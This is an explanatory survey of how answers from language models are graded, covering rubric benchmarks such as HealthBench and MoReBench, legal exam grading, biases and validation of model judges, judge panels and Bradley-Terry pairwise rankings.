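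Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines several of these methods in one index. A language model checks answers to HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, while a grading server marks another benchmark's formulas, numbers and Python functions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its grading in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. Small differences between scores graded before and after such an update may therefore come from the grader, so regrading the old answers before comparing them is safer.

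## How do rubrics grade questions that have several defensible answers?

Answer matching works only if the reference answer determines what counts as correct. Asked whether a company should recall a product, two experts might write equally good reference answers that disagree. A rubric instead lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item, so two answers with opposite conclusions can both score well.

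### Building a rubric

Suppose a company has sold 20,000 heaters. Three have overheated, nobody has been hurt, and the engineers don't yet know the cause. The company could defensibly recall every heater now, or it could stop sales and warn owners while the engineers investigate. A rubric for this question might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the risk of injury against the cost of a recall, using the facts of the case | +5 | Meets it |
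| Says what new evidence would change the recommendation | +3 | Doesn't meet it |
| Makes a clear recommendation that follows from its reasons | +2 | Meets it |
| States a cause of the overheating as fact | −4 | Triggers the penalty |

The sample answer earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of a possible 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, so it scores 30%.

No criterion gives points for recommending a recall or for rejecting one. A criterion worth +5 for "recommends a recall" would turn the rubric into an answer key. Under the third criterion, the grader looks at the conclusion only to check that the reasons support it.

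An answer that met only the second criterion would also score 30%, even though it neither weighed risks nor made a recommendation. Results for each criterion are therefore more informative than the total score.

Experts in the subject usually write the criteria, which takes time. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that experts spent about three hours on each question in one Chinese legal benchmark, including writing its rubric.

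A language model can draft criteria much faster if an official answer exists. For *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a model split the official answers to Brazilian university entrance exams into equally weighted yes/no criteria. One question is about what ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, does in muscle contraction. The official answer is that it provides the energy to separate the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. The three criteria are that the answer mentions energy, the separation of the cross-bridges, and the two proteins. An answer can leave out the separation, which is the step the question is about, and still score two thirds. Unequal weights could fix this, but somebody would have to decide which criterion matters most.

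Criteria also differ in how many questions they fit. "The answer is factually correct" fits any question, but the grader has to know the facts. "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" specifies exactly what the grader should look for, but it fits very few questions.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade medical advice. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations came partly from language models and partly from people trying to expose models' weaknesses. The tested model writes the next reply in each conversation.

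Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and following instructions. A model judge checks whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total points for all the positive criteria.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, which tests their own company's medical assistant. A user describes a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids to support blood pressure, and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user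 to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the user to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −12%. Omitting the call for help lowered its score by 20 points, because it missed the 10-point reward and also received the 10-point penalty. Giving that advice late in the reply would have lowered the score by only 10.

Accounts differ on what to do with negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each one to zero before averaging. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official method keeps the negative scores and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. Raising negative scores to zero makes a model that sometimes gives terrible advice look better. For example, a model that scored 80% on one conversation and −12% on another would average 40% by the first method and 34%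 by the second.

OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts using macro-F1, which averages how well two graders match on "met" and on "not met". Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated the check on 3,000 graded examples. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians about as well as they matched one another, scoring 0.707 compared with 0.681, and its score was close to the original 0.709.

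This check covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. In the part of HealthBench that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. Those may be easier to apply because they name the fact to look for, but the check didn't test that.

The categories make the scores easier to interpret. When Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google, its AI-written summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. A single total would not show that incompleteness was the summaries' main weakness.

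*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, in April 2026 to test models on consultations, medical writing and research. It contains 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, and its scoring adjusts for length because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that combines medical benchmarks into an index, dropped the original HealthBench because it didn't separate eight recent models well enough, but kept HealthBench Professional. The index's top ten models all scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions.

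### Errors that no criterion mentions

A rubric can deduct points only for errors that its criteria cover. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss serious errors. They started with answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to medical questions. Another model inserted a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a drug that the patient shouldn't take, and left the rest unchanged. The team then graded both versions with each benchmark's own rubric and judge. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, looked at 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

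On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, the most common result was a tie. The team measured how often the original answer scored higher, counting each tie as half, so chance would give 0.5. HealthBench reached 0.60, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. HealthBench Professional may therefore be better than HealthBench at separating models but worse at detecting a dangerous sentence. It averaged 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench, so fewer facts were likely to affect the score.

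Criteria written for one question caught more errors than general ones (0.61 compared with 0.54), but only if they named the specific fact that the error altered. Rubrics often covered wrong treatments and failures to recognize emergencies because physicians could foresee these errors, but nobody can list every wrong dose an answer might contain.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. When they added a criterion for each type of error, the judge caught 91% of the invented studies but often flagged real studies as invented. They also had a model look up each claim online for 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and the team couldn't tell how many of those claims were wrong. Neither method is ready to replace a clinician's reading, but a search for unsupported claims could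 show the clinician where to look.

### Legal exams

Law graders routinely face questions with several defensible answers. A student writes an opinion applying the law to a given set of facts, and two good lawyers may reach different results.

Human graders disagree widely about these answers. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation for one professor's grades was 0.58, so a large part of the variation in grades came from the graders instead of the essays. The average of all 17 grades was far more reliable, at 0.96. That is what theory predicts if the professors' errors are independent, since the reliability of an average of n graders is then

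nr/(1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one. With r = 0.58, it would take seven professors to reach 0.90, which no law school could afford for every exam.

More recent German studies found similar results. In one, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams on Germany's 18-point scale, using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average. In another study, by Strecker and colleagues, the spread was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one, so a rubric can remove much of the disagreement but not all of it.

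German law also limits how graders may treat an unexpected answer. Because exams that control entry to a profession affect the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1991 that graders may not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. A grader may still give fewer points for a weak argument. Graders also may not penalise the same error twice, for example by deducting points again for later steps that follow logically from it.

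Nagl compares eight methods for grading legal answers. The last column of the table gives the evidence on how each method treats a defensible alternative answer.

| Method | Basis of the grade | Defensible alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Person without a rubric | The grader's own judgement | An expert can recognise one that nobody foresaw |
| Person with a rubric | Criteria written in advance | Get credit if the rubric lists them or the grader departs from it |
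| Multiple choice and other closed formats | Answer key | Count as wrong |
| Text similarity | Wording of a reference answer | Lose points for using different words |
| Model judge with a reference answer | One expert solution | Tend to lose points for taking another route |
| Model judge with general criteria | Qualities such as clarity and correctness | No tests yet |
| Model judge with criteria for the question | Criteria written in advance | No tests yet |
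| Pairwise comparison | Another answer to the same question | No tests yet |

Nagl favours criteria written for the question, mainly because the student and the examiner can both check how the grader applied them. Such criteria also seem to improve agreement with human graders. Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student answers from four US law school exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with only a simple prompt.

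Such correlations are weak evidence that a judge can grade alternative answers fairly. If most students take the expected route, a judge can agree closely with the professor overall while failing the few who argue well for a different result. According to Nagl, nobody has yet tested an automatic grader of legal answers with defensible alternatives or with errors that follow from an earlier mistake. The nearest evidence comes from Thai bar exam answers on which three examiners had disagreed because the grading rules didn't cover the issue. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores at or near the majority's, and none reproduced the minority's reading, although it was also defensible. But the examiners disagreed about how to grade a given answer, rather than comparing two good solutions.

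It is hard to write a rubric that treats alternative answers fairly. Suppose that the first part of a case, worth four points, is whether a contract exists, and the second, worth six, is what the seller owes under it. A student who argues defensibly that there is no contract never reaches the second part, and so can earn at most four of the ten points. If the grader counts only the first part, the student can earn 100% for less than half of the work. Nagl suggests giving each line of argument its own steps, weighted so that equally good work earns equal points, and sending any argument that nobody foresaw to the examiner.

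Adding up points can also hide an error that should fail the whole answer. In a Polish study by Karp and colleagues, a language model graded three model-written judgments for a professional legal exam. It had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. In the heater example, an answer that met every positive criterion and triggered the penalty would still score 60%. If stating an unproven cause could put customers in danger, the rubric should cap the total instead of deducting four points. No one has checked whether such a cap would have changed the Polish results.

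### Moral dilemmas

*MoReBench* (2025), a moral reasoning benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas, tested whether its rubrics favour one side. The rubrics grade how a model reasons about a dilemma and don't set a correct verdict. One dilemma is whether a research assistant should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act on its own.

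The team recruited 53 people with a doctorate or professional experience related to moral philosophy. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed them. The 23,018 criteria fall into five groups. The last column shows how often 14 models from 2025 satisfied them. A model satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes.

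| Group | What the criteria check | Share of criteria | Average satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Systematic reasoning with support | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | How conflicting considerations weigh against each other | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Possible actions and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% |
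| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

About three quarters of the criteria therefore concern the reasoning rather than the outcome. The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how they weighed considerations against each other. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because a model can satisfy a negative criterion by not mentioning the subject.

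An answer that satisfies every criterion is meant to score 100, and one that does everything wrong is meant to score 0. The simplest rule that fits this description divides the weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight. Under this rule, the sample answer about the heaters would score 7 out of 14, or 50%, compared with 30% under HealthBench's rule. A blank page would score 4 out of 14, or 29%, because it avoids the penalty. It would score only about 10% on *MoReBench*, which has few negative criteria. Still, percentages from two rubric benchmarks aren't comparable unless the scoring rules are the same.

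To test the rubrics for bias, the team had experts write essays on 30 dilemmas. One group wrote a strong argument for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another argued for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rubrics also gave significantly different scores to essays that the experts had deliberately written at low, medium and high quality.

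This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it appears. Because the team assigned the conclusions at random, a rubric that favoured one side would help the first group on some dilemmas and the second group on others. Over 30 dilemmas, these effects would largely cancel, even if every rubric was biased. A better test would measure the size of the gap between the two essays' scores on each dilemma. It would also need several essays for each side, to separate rubric bias from differences between writers.

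The model scores also depend on what the judge read. The main results come from the models' chains of thought, which for most commercial models are summaries supplied by the company. The low scores of Google's Gemini models could therefore partly reflect short summaries. Longer text is also more likely to meet criteria, and in several model families a smaller model with a longer chain of thought beat the largest one. The team's second score adjusts for length by dividing the first score by the average number of characters, in thousands. This can overcorrect. For example, a model that scores 80 with 2,000 characters drops to 40, while one that scores 30 with 500 characters rises to 60.

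### Criteria or an official answer?

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested which part of a rubric makes model judges agree. The questions came from Taiwanese national exams. Each full rubric contained criteria with defined levels of credit, plus the official answer if the examiners had published one. Six versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 questions and then graded the answers.

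For 12 of the questions, Lin removed parts of the rubric and had the judges grade the same answers again. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the judges.

| What the judges received with the question and answer | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges agree much less and raised their scores by 7.4% of full marks. They could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question, which they could probably work out for themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the differences between the writers' scores shrank to about a third of their original size.

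The evidence that rubric writers can skip the criteria comes only from nine of the 12 questions, those with an official answer, where the judge's task is close to answer matching. The other three were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with no guidance. The essay results don't show whether the criteria helped, because the six writers' scores differed by at most 4% of full marks however much guidance the judges had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good writing from bad.

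Highly reliable grades can also be unfair. If six judges all compare a legal opinion with the same official solution, they may all reject the same defensible alternative. Lin's study couldn't detect this error because no human graded the answers. Its only accuracy checks were whether blank answers scored zero and official answers scored close to full marks, and they did. The comparison used 12 questions from one country's exams, so the exact figures could easily change in another study.

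If no official answer exists, the criteria have to supply the facts that the judge would otherwise take from it. Farrow and colleagues provide some evidence that criteria can do this. In a separate experiment, their judges used detailed rubrics to compare correct medical answers with false ones. On the hardest pairs, removing the criteria that named specific facts raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%. It also lowered a measure of how often the correct answer scored higher, from 0.79 to 0.66. For the heaters, such a criterion might require the answer to mention that the cause is unknown, so the company can't tell which heaters are safe. An answer could meet this criterion whether it supports or opposes the recall.

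Results from German law exams also suggest that grading criteria can matter more than a sample solution. Nagl reports that Al Zubaer and colleagues gave GPT-5 a sample solution, a grading scheme or both. The scheme improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than the solution did, and both together improved it most. But the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders, so a rubric that works with one judge model needs to be retested with another.

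## When can a language model be trusted to grade?

A model judge is good enough for a task if it agrees with qualified people about as often as they agree with one another, and if its mistakes don't favour some of the tested models over others. Whether a judge meets this standard depends on the task, the reference material it receives and the models it grades.

### Common errors

| Error | How to measure it |
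|---|---|
| Leniency | Count the wrong answers that the judge passes |
| Position preference | Show each pair of answers in both orders and count how often the first one wins |
| Length preference | Count how often the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers |
| Self-preference | Compare the judge's errors on its own model family's answers with its errors on other answers |
| Variation between runs | Have the judge grade the same answers again and count the changed verdicts |

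Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges, from GPT-4o to models released in early 2026. Each judge chose the better of two answers and saw every pair in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would pick the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 differed from half by only 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, by 19.2. Some 2026 models therefore still have a position preference, at least with their built-in reasoning switched off, as it was in this study. Researchers can reduce this bias by asking in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties, or avoid it by grading each answer separately.

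Qwen 3 8B also had the most repeatable verdicts of the 16 judges that the team ran several times, with a reliability of 0.992. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability alone does not show that a judge grades well. Most of the other judges were fairly stable too, but the team had set them to minimise randomness. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a small check with different settings, in which GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 rubric criteria. Averaging several runs reduces the error from this random variation.

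Evidence on whether language-model judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict for any of their judges. This is surprising because longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge should choose them somewhat more often. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose a complete answer over a shortened version of it, as they should. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handle images as well as text were more easily swayed by extra words than by the order of the answers. Length preference may have shrunk, but each judge still needs to be checked for it.

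Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge may give its own family high scores simply because the answers are good. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* used three judges and counted how often each one passed an answer that the other two failed. If a judge does this more often for models from its own company, it is probably favouring them. The method needs no human grades, but it can't detect a preference that the judges share. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to score their own answers higher, whereas *Judging the Judges* found that judges didn't consistently favour their own family. Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer is a sensible precaution, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that authorship labels can bias verdicts in either direction.

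Language models also still grade leniently. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five model judges with human experts on 302 answers, using a rubric that mostly deducts points for errors. Four of the five scored the answers too high on average. Grok 4.3 was only 2 points too high on average because many of its errors cancelled out, but its score for a typical answer was 13 points off.

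Some language models grade more strictly than people on some tasks. Rao and Callison-Burch found that recent GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek judges gave lower scores than human raters on six of seven collections with graded scales. On essays by English learners, 36% of the human ratings were in the top levels, compared with at most about 4% of each judge's ratings.

### Questions the judge can't answer itself

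Leniency is especially likely when the judge doesn't know the correct answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, and the team dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

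Five of the models then served as judges. They had also answered the questions themselves, so the team could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa between the judges and the human graders on two tasks, choosing the correct answer from a pair and marking a single answer as pass or fail.

| Reference given to the judge | Pairs, judge knew the answer | Pairs, judge didn't | Single answers, judge knew the answer | Single answers, judge didn't |
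|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| The judge's own answer | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| An expert's answer | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Without an expert's answer, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrong themselves. Giving them an expert's answer removed most of the problem, and Qwen 2.5 7B with one could grade better than the much larger GPT-4o without one.

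A model can write the reference answer, but the answer has to be right. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with an expert's answer, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the team gave the judges a plausible but wrong reference. Flawed references aren't rare, since 15 of the 40 that came with the MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

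The judges also marked more of their own wrong answers as correct than of other models' wrong answers, especially when they weren't given an expert's answer. This could come from a bias towards their own answers or from gaps in their knowledge. A model that has learned a false claim will accept it in any answer, and its own answers are the most likely to contain it.

These judges date from 2024, and newer ones perform better. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labelled for correctness, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. But researchers often want to test the newest models on questions that are hard for them, and many of those questions will also be hard for a judge of similar ability.

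### The same judges on different kinds of physics work

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark work that people had already marked. The exam and textbook answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the essays and plots came from students and models. The table shows how closely the models' ranking matched the human ranking. The figures use the average of the five models' marks, except for the plots, which only three models could read.

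| Work | Material given to the judges | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam answers | No solution | 0.70 |
| 1,151 school and textbook answers | No solution | 0.85 |
| The same answers | Correct solution | 0.89 |
| The same answers | False solution | 0.77 |
| 55 scripts of five short essays | No guidance | 0.09 |
| The same scripts | Marking guidance | −0.04 |
| The same scripts | Guidance and five marked examples | 0.03 |
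| 1,400 scientific plots | A 0–5 scale and the preceding notebook | 0.84 to 0.91 |

On the school and textbook questions, giving the models a correct solution reduced their average grading error from 12.7% of the available marks to 8.3%. Giving them a false solution, for example one with a changed sign or a number ten times too large, raised it to 31.6%. The models evidently relied more on the solution than on the physics they had learned.

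Giving the models correct solutions mainly made them less lenient. Without solutions, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. With solutions, they did so for only two. The opposite error became slightly more common: all five gave zero to 12 fully correct answers, up from nine. In one case without a solution, the models rejected 9.361 yards as the difference between two pitches because the expected answer was 9.4.

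The study can't show whether the models are bad at judging essays, because the human markers barely agreed with each other either. Their average rank correlation was 0.05, so there was hardly any shared ranking for a model to match.

It does show that a small average error can be misleading. With the marked examples, the models' average error on the essays fell from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, less than the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed. Yet the models couldn't reproduce the human ranking. They had mostly learned what mark an essay usually gets. Judging from the spread of the human marks, a grader that gave every essay 66 would have been off by only two or three marks on average.

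The models also generally marked the AI essays lower than the human ones, although people gave the two groups almost identical average marks. This is a counterexample to the idea that models favour machine-written text.

### Locked rubrics and quoted evidence

Finer grading scales make the judge's task harder. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade short science answers using a reference answer and grading guidelines. Its agreement with human grades (kappa) was 0.51 with two categories, correct and incorrect, and 0.34 with five. It often graded irrelevant answers as partially correct.

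Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, designed a system called RULERS to make such grading more consistent. It works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist once. The software then locks the checklist and uses it unchanged for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence from the text. Where possible, software checks that the evidence is really there.
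3. A program combines the marks and uses up to 200 human-scored texts to convert them to the human scale. If a text's raw score is higher than 80% of the raw scores in this sample, it gets roughly the score that 80% of the human scores fall below.

Suppose a rubric scores organisation from 1 to 6 using four checklist items, which the judge marks 2, 2, 1 and 0. That is 5 of 8 possible points, so the raw score is 1 + 5 × 5/8 = 4.1, which rounds to 4. The third stage can raise or lower the final score if the judge is usually stricter or more lenient than people.

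The table shows how closely GPT-4o mini's scores agree with human scores, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The middle column shows agreement after applying the third stage to scores the model gave directly.

| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, matched to the human scale | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
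| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

On the argumentative essays, about a third of the improvement comes from matching the scale, and the rest comes from the checklist and how the system uses it. On the summaries, the gain over matched direct scores is small enough to be due to chance, and other methods did better with Llama judges.

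The benefit of the quoted evidence is less clear. Removing it lowered agreement on the argumentative essays from 0.71 to 0.68, a difference smaller than the margin of error. More certainly, the quotations let a person see what the judge relied on. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the text, but somebody still has to decide whether it meets the criterion. The four judges in the study were old by late 2026, and newer ones might gain less. People or models can also write answers to sway a judge, which is one reason Hong and colleagues recommend regular human spot checks.

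### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, researchers can draw a random sample of answers from every model in the comparison and have at least two qualified people grade each answer without seeing the judge's grade. They can then compare how often the judge agrees with these people to how often the people agree with one another.

Both comparisons should use the same answers and the same measure. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs but had a kappa of only 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. With three equally common verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), however, correcting for chance would reduce 84.9% only to

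(0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

The human baseline can also be unfair, because the markers' own marks may help set the reference they are compared with. On the school and textbook physics questions, human markers differed from the reference by an average of 5.1% of the marks, compared with 8.3% for models given solutions, but the reference was usually the majority vote of those same human markers. It is fairer to compare each person with the other graders, as Rao and Callison-Burch did.

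The sample should come from the task at hand, because a judge that does well on one task may do poorly on another. Among the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but 20th at recognising correct answers on JudgeBench.

A human-graded sample also makes it possible to correct the judge's pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a share θ of a model's answers are right, the judge will pass

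P = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (P + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 60% of a model's answers. The corrected rate is

(0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40/0.75 = 53%

The judge's leniency had added about seven points. But the correction is only as precise as the two error rates. If those rates came from a sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, that sample alone would give the correction a 95% margin of error of about six points either way.

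Applying the same correction to every model can also mislead. If a second model also has a 60% pass rate but writes more convincing wrong answers, the judge's specificity on them might be only 0.70. The second model's corrected rate would then be 0.30/0.65, or 46%. That is seven points below the first model's corrected rate, so the human-graded sample needs answers from each model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of answers.

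A judge can't replace most of the human grading of frontier models, whatever method is used to correct its verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, combining its verdicts with human labels can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. Judges save more labels when they are clearly better at the task than the tested model, or when a reference answer makes grading much easier than answering.

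### Why a panel keeps the errors its members share

A majority vote works well if the judges make independent errors. Three judges that are each wrong on 20% of answers would then produce a wrong majority on only

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

Now suppose that 15% of the answers mislead all three judges, and that each judge makes its other errors independently. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong on about 16% of the answers. Adding more judges of the same kind can't bring the majority's error rate below 15%.

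Rao and Callison-Burch found that model judges make many of the same errors, even when they work differently. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with ordinary language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 human-labelled verdicts on rubric criteria. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. The ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but were significantly more accurate than either decision model in at most six of 27 comparisons.

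On the 84 errors about which Jev had been most confident, the three ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of these errors. For the Decider, the three judges' figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible. Of the 72 from collections with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62. The judges may also have lacked grading conventions that the raters knew. Either way, the judges' combined grades weren't significantly closer to the human labels than the best single judge's grades.

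The physics study found a similar result. On the university exams, the average of the five models' marks had an error of 21.6% of the available marks, compared with 20.2% for Claude alone. A panel can also hide differences in how its judges interpret a criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges whose own verdicts were fairly stable still disagreed with one another, particularly about cultural sensitivity. A majority vote would produce a verdict in such cases without showing which interpretation was right.

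Panels are more useful for finding answers that a person should check. On the school and textbook physics questions, the judges disagreed most where their average mark was furthest from the human one. Sending the most disputed 20% of answers to a person would have caught 59% of the total marking error. Disagreement predicted error less well on the university exams and not at all on the essays.

Agreement between repeated runs of one judge is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each answer and kept a verdict only if enough runs agreed. When they raised the required agreement from 55% to 95%, accuracy on right-or-wrong grading rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, but the share of answers graded fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. Even at the 95% threshold, almost one verdict in five was wrong. People therefore also need to check a random sample of the answers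 on which the judges agree.

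## How can answers be graded when nobody has an agreed answer or rubric?

Some questions have neither a reference answer nor criteria that experts accept. Reviewers disagree about what makes a research paper worth publishing, and open problems in mathematics have no known answer. Graders can still compare answers with one another, with other people's views, with the same model's other answers, or with what happens later.

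### Pairwise comparison

In a pairwise comparison, a person or a model judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The grader doesn't have to say what makes an answer good. Public rankings such as Chatbot Arena collect many such votes and turn them into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each language model a strength s, and the probability that A beats B is

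P(A beats B) = s_A/(s_A + s_B)

Rankings usually convert strengths to ratings, with R = 400 log₁₀ s plus a constant. The formula then becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives a model a 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, chance of winning. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared even if they were never paired in a vote, because if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time.

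The Bradley-Terry model assumes that quality lies on a single scale. Suppose voters prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its detail and C to A for its caution, each time by 64% to 36%. The model will give all three the same rating and wrongly predict an even split for every pair.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparisons recover a known order of quality better than rubrics. The 30 tasks came from commercial legal practice, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to write three answers to each task, one excellent, one good and one intermediate in six respects, including depth, precision and judgement. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each one with a rubric written by legal experts. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience.

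| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the better answer (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers combined | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations overstate the difference between the methods for a single lawyer. About 17 lawyers voted on each pair of levels in each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The rubrics provided less information to combine, since about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

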